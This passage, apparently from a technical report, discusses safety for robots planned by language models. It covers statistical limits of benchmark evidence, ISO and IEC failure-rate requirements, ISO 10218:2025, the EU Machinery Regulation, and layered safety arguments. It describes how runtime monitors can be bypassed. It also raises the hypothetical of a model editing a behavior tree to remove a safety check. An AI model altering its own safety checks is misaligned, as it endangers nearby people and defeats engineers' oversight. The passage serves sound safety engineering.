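The first assumption tends to fail months after the robot is finished. If a colleague installs another navigation client and doesn't add it to the configuration of Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor, the new client's goals go directly to Nav2. An administrator can reduce this risk by using ROS 2's optional security features to restrict which programs may send commands to the base.

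The rules miss the hazard posed by the broom. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* points out that such checks catch only what an engineer thought to check for. It takes its definitions from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, in which a hazard (the protruding handle) leads to harm through a hazardous situation (a person within reach of it). An engineer who works backwards from the harm would probably arrive at a broader predicate, "nothing sticks out beyond the footprint", of which `arm_folded` is only one part.

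The fire door is the hardest case because the rule works exactly as written. A robot that the rule keeps from moving is usually harmless, but here it obstructs an escape route. The engineer needs an exception, such as letting a person standing next to the robot move it very slowly with its arm out.

### What 500 commands without a violation show

For a rule in a prompt, the evidence is statistical. In Bajrami and colleagues' simulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each went through 500 commands without a violation in each of the two test conditions. Suppose that every command has the same chance p of a violation and that the commands are independent. As in the earlier calculation for false passes, setting the chance of n clean commands, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on p:

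p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 500, the bound is about 0.6 percent per command.

But the commands are not independent, because they came from five sessions of 100, and within a session the model's input includes its own earlier answers. A mistake can therefore recur from one command to the next. Nine of GPT-4o-mini's 19 violations with the full history were of the battery rule, mostly because the model moved the robot on several commands in a row without checking the charge again.

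The session totals also show that the violations were not independent. If the 19 violations had occurred independently across the 500 commands, a session of 100 commands would have had only a 2 percent chance of having none (0.962¹⁰⁰). Three of the five sessions had none, which would happen less than once in 10,000 such experiments if violations were independent.

Counting sessions is safer. Five clean sessions give a 95 percent upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), so up to 45 percent of sessions could still contain a violation. Even that bound is optimistic, because all five sessions used the same script and provide little evidence about other situations. Only 17 commands per session tested the speed rule, or 85 in all, and 85 independent successes would give an upper bound of 3.5 percent on the violation rate per command.

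A coded rule is deterministic, so an engineer can read the code and test it once on each side of the tolerance instead of 500 times. The remaining doubt is whether the six assumptions hold.

### Failure rates in ISO 13849 and IEC 61508

Safety standards for machines limit how often a protective function may fail. ISO 13849 grades the safety-related parts of a control system by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, both standards limit the hourly rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that stop the function from protecting people.

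If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below λ, an engineer needs about 3/λ hours without a failure:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | For one robot running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL b, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
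| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years |
| PL d, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| PL e, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |

A fleet of 1,000 robots would accumulate three million hours in about four months, but any change to the function would restart the count.

If the prompt rule applies ten times an hour, a bound of 0.6 percent per command allows up to 0.06 violations per hour, which is 60,000 times the limit for PL d. The comparison is rough because a model's violation is not quite the same as a dangerous failure of a protective device. The model's true rate may also be far below the bound, but 500 commands are too few to show whether it is.

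Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take about 30 million independent trials without a violation. A large company might be able to afford that many text-only trials. But the trials would support a claim about the robot only if they were as varied as the situations it will face at work, and nobody knows how to write such a test set.

Manufacturers of safety devices calculate the failure rate instead of running a device for 342 years to measure it. They base the calculation on failure data for the components, the share of faults that built-in diagnostics detect, and whether a second channel can take over when the first one fails.

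This calculation doesn't work for software because software faults don't develop unpredictably, as wear in a relay does. A program that reads the wrong joint has that fault from the first day, on every robot that runs it. The standards therefore regulate the development of safety software, including how developers write requirements, review and test code, and control later changes.

### Why an ordinary ROS 2 monitor does not qualify

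Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor enforces its properties correctly in their scenarios, but it wouldn't meet these standards. An ordinary operating system can pause the monitor or its oracle to run something else, so the time to reach a verdict has no guaranteed upper limit. The benchmark reports median times, which is reasonable for research, but a protective function needs a guaranteed worst-case time.

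A second obstacle is the hardware. ISO 13849 describes several categories of architecture, and in category 3 no single fault may remove the protection. If the planner, the monitor and the oracle all run on one computer, a single frozen processor stops all of them, possibly while the robot is driving.

The guarantees also depend on the sensors. Bajrami and colleagues' two rules on distance use readings from their humanoid's depth camera, which they acknowledge isn't safety-rated. They say that no rule depends on the camera's accuracy because the robot must stop if the camera disconnects. That stop protects people when a measurement is missing, but not when a connected camera reports 1.1 metres for a person who is 0.8 metres away.

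A safety engineer would solve the folded-arm problem with less software. They could put two switches in the cradle where the folded arm rests and wire each one separately to a safety controller, a small computer with two processors that check each other. The controller would allow the wheels to turn only while both switches are closed. A broken wire reads as an open switch, so it also stops the robot. If only one switch is closed, the controller stops the robot and keeps it stopped until someone finds the fault. Safety-rated motor drives can brake the wheels before cutting their power. To detect people in the robot's path, engineers usually connect a safety-rated laser scanner to the same controller.

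This design is cruder than a predicate because the switches recognize only the STOWED pose, so the robot could no longer drive in the CARRY pose that the monitor permits. To allow that, the engineer would have to install safety-rated position sensors in the joints or limit the robot to a speed that is safe with a load in front of it.

Some versions of ROS 2 are meant for safety-critical work. Apex.AI sells one for vehicles and announced in 2021 that the certification body TÜV NORD had certified it at the highest level of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. Space ROS, which NASA and several companies started, adds code analysis and documentation to help a team qualify its software for a space mission, but it isn't itself certified. Either could be a better base for a monitor than standard ROS 2, but a certificate for the framework doesn't cover the rule that an engineer writes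 on top of it, the sensor that supplies `arm_folded`, or the computer's wiring.

### ISO 10218:2025

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it. Freda and Pera (2025) report that new editions of both parts came out in February 2025. Robots now belong to Class I or Class II, depending on what the manipulator could do without its safety functions. A manufacturer therefore can't move a strong, fast arm into the less demanding class by limiting its speed in software. According to ANSI, the new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements.

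The previous editions required PL d and category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the new editions have largely dropped this rule, and an annex in Part 2 assigns a level to almost every safety function. Part 1 also has an annex on performance, which IDEC lists as normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from a maker of robot controllers, gives the new minimum as a choice of three options:

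- PL d with category 3
- SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault
- SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour

A manufacturer would need about 6.8 million failure-free hours, or some 770 years, to demonstrate the third option by testing alone. By calculation, however, a single channel could meet it. ELE Times gives the example of hardware with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and diagnostics that detect 90 percent of dangerous faults. Sixty-two years is about 543,000 hours, so the hardware has about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The diagnostics miss a tenth of these, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The full calculation gives a higher rate, partly because the diagnostics can fail too.

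ISO 10218 contains no separate rules for software. According to Validas, the standard refers developers to ISO 13849-1 or to IEC 62061, which applies the approach of IEC 61508 to machinery.

Bajrami and colleagues modeled their prompt rules on protective measures in Part 2. For example, their rule about slowing down within a metre of a person corresponds to the standard's speed and separation monitoring. Although the wording is similar, the prompt rules have no performance level.

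Many of the robots that language models now control are outside the standard's scope. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public from Part 1. Part 2 excludes mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). The folded-arm rule concerns this combination, so its engineer also has to consult standards such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks or ISO 13482 for service robots, and do a separate risk assessment of the arm and base together.

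### The EU Machinery Regulation

In Europe, the folded-arm rule is close to being law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. One clause covers machines with parts, such as a crane's jib, that must be in a particular position before the machine can move safely. Movement must depend on those parts being in a safe position, unless this causes other risks. The clause applies to movement and not only to starting, so the natural reading is that a robot needs a guard as well as a precondition. The exception for other risks would cover the robot in the fire door.

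Several other requirements match problems with enforced rules:

| What the regulation requires | Where it matters for robot skills |
|---|---|
| nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command | a monitor stuck in "violated" could reject an operator's request to cancel a drive |
| a part or a held object must not fall | cutting all power could make an arm drop its load |
| the machine must not make dangerous changes to its own settings or rules, even while learning | a model that repairs a behavior tree could remove `ArmFolded` |
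| an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders | a robot whose planner runs in the cloud needs its checks on board |

Autonomous mobile machines must also work in a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. Machines specially designed for temporary use in research laboratories are exempt from the regulation.

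The strictest procedure applies when machine learning performs a safety function. The regulation puts safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" on a short list of high-risk products whose assessment must involve an independent body. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a vision model that stopped learning before the robot left the factory. For autonomous machines with such behavior, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

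The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but a correction in July 2023 changed it, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. An amendment in 2026 left the corrected date unchanged, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The new edition of ISO 10218 has been a harmonized standard since 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it are presumed to conform, but only to the old directive.

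The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. Without it, a machine with a learned safety function could have had to meet the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The amendment requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements to the Machinery Regulation, in rules that must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, and the existing safety requirements apply in full. The Council of the European Union (2026) has also published the text of a further proposed amendment on digitalization and common specifications.

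The 2026 amendment also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Convenience or automation alone doesn't count. A vision model that stops the robot near people would meet this definition, but a language model that plans errands would not. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep safety functions out of the planner. If a rule in the prompt were the only thing keeping the arm folded, the manufacturer could hardly argue that the model had no safety function, and would need evidence that current tests can't provide.

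### From the certified stop to the prompt

A safety argument states why a machine's risks are acceptable and gives evidence for each claim. For a robot with a language-model planner, it can assign a different claim to each layer:

| Layer | What it does about the arm | Evidence | What the argument can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety controller, switches and brakes | stops the wheels when the arm leaves its cradle | calculated failure rate, certified parts, tests of each fault | people are protected even if all the software above fails |
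| executive or runtime monitor | refuses the drive, or cancels it if the arm comes out | code review, tests with the arm out | the safety controller rarely has to act |
| behavior tree | folds the arm and resumes the drive | model checking, simulation | the robot recovers without help |
| prompt | reminds the model to include `fold_arm` in its plan | benchmark results | the software rejects fewer plans |

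The European Union's regulation requires the manufacturer to eliminate hazards where possible before adding any of these layers. For example, an arm that fits inside the footprint in every pose needs no folded-arm rule, and a light, slow robot with a padded arm may be safe enough with a simpler rule. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup for other measures, so an emergency stop can't replace the interlock.

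The claims hold only if the layers fail independently. If the safety controller got the arm's position from the same joint sensor as the executive, one slipped belt would give both the wrong position. The switches in the cradle avoid this because they detect the arm itself.

The upper layers still contribute to safety, even though the argument relies on the lowest layer to prevent injuries. At the limit for PL d, a protective function has about a 0.9 percent chance per year of failing dangerously. Suppose the switches and controller fail this way without anyone noticing. If the executive lets through one unsafe drive every two days, as in the earlier example of a check with a 5 percent false-pass rate, the robot will probably drive with its arm out within a week. If the executive lets through only one unsafe drive every ten years, a yearly inspection will find the fault first about 95 percent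 of the time.

For hazards that no certified device detects, such as hot coffee in a cup or a chisel held blade first, the engineer has to limit the damage they can do if the upper layers miss them. The engineer can have the robot carry coffee only in cups with lids and put tools down on a table for the person to pick up.
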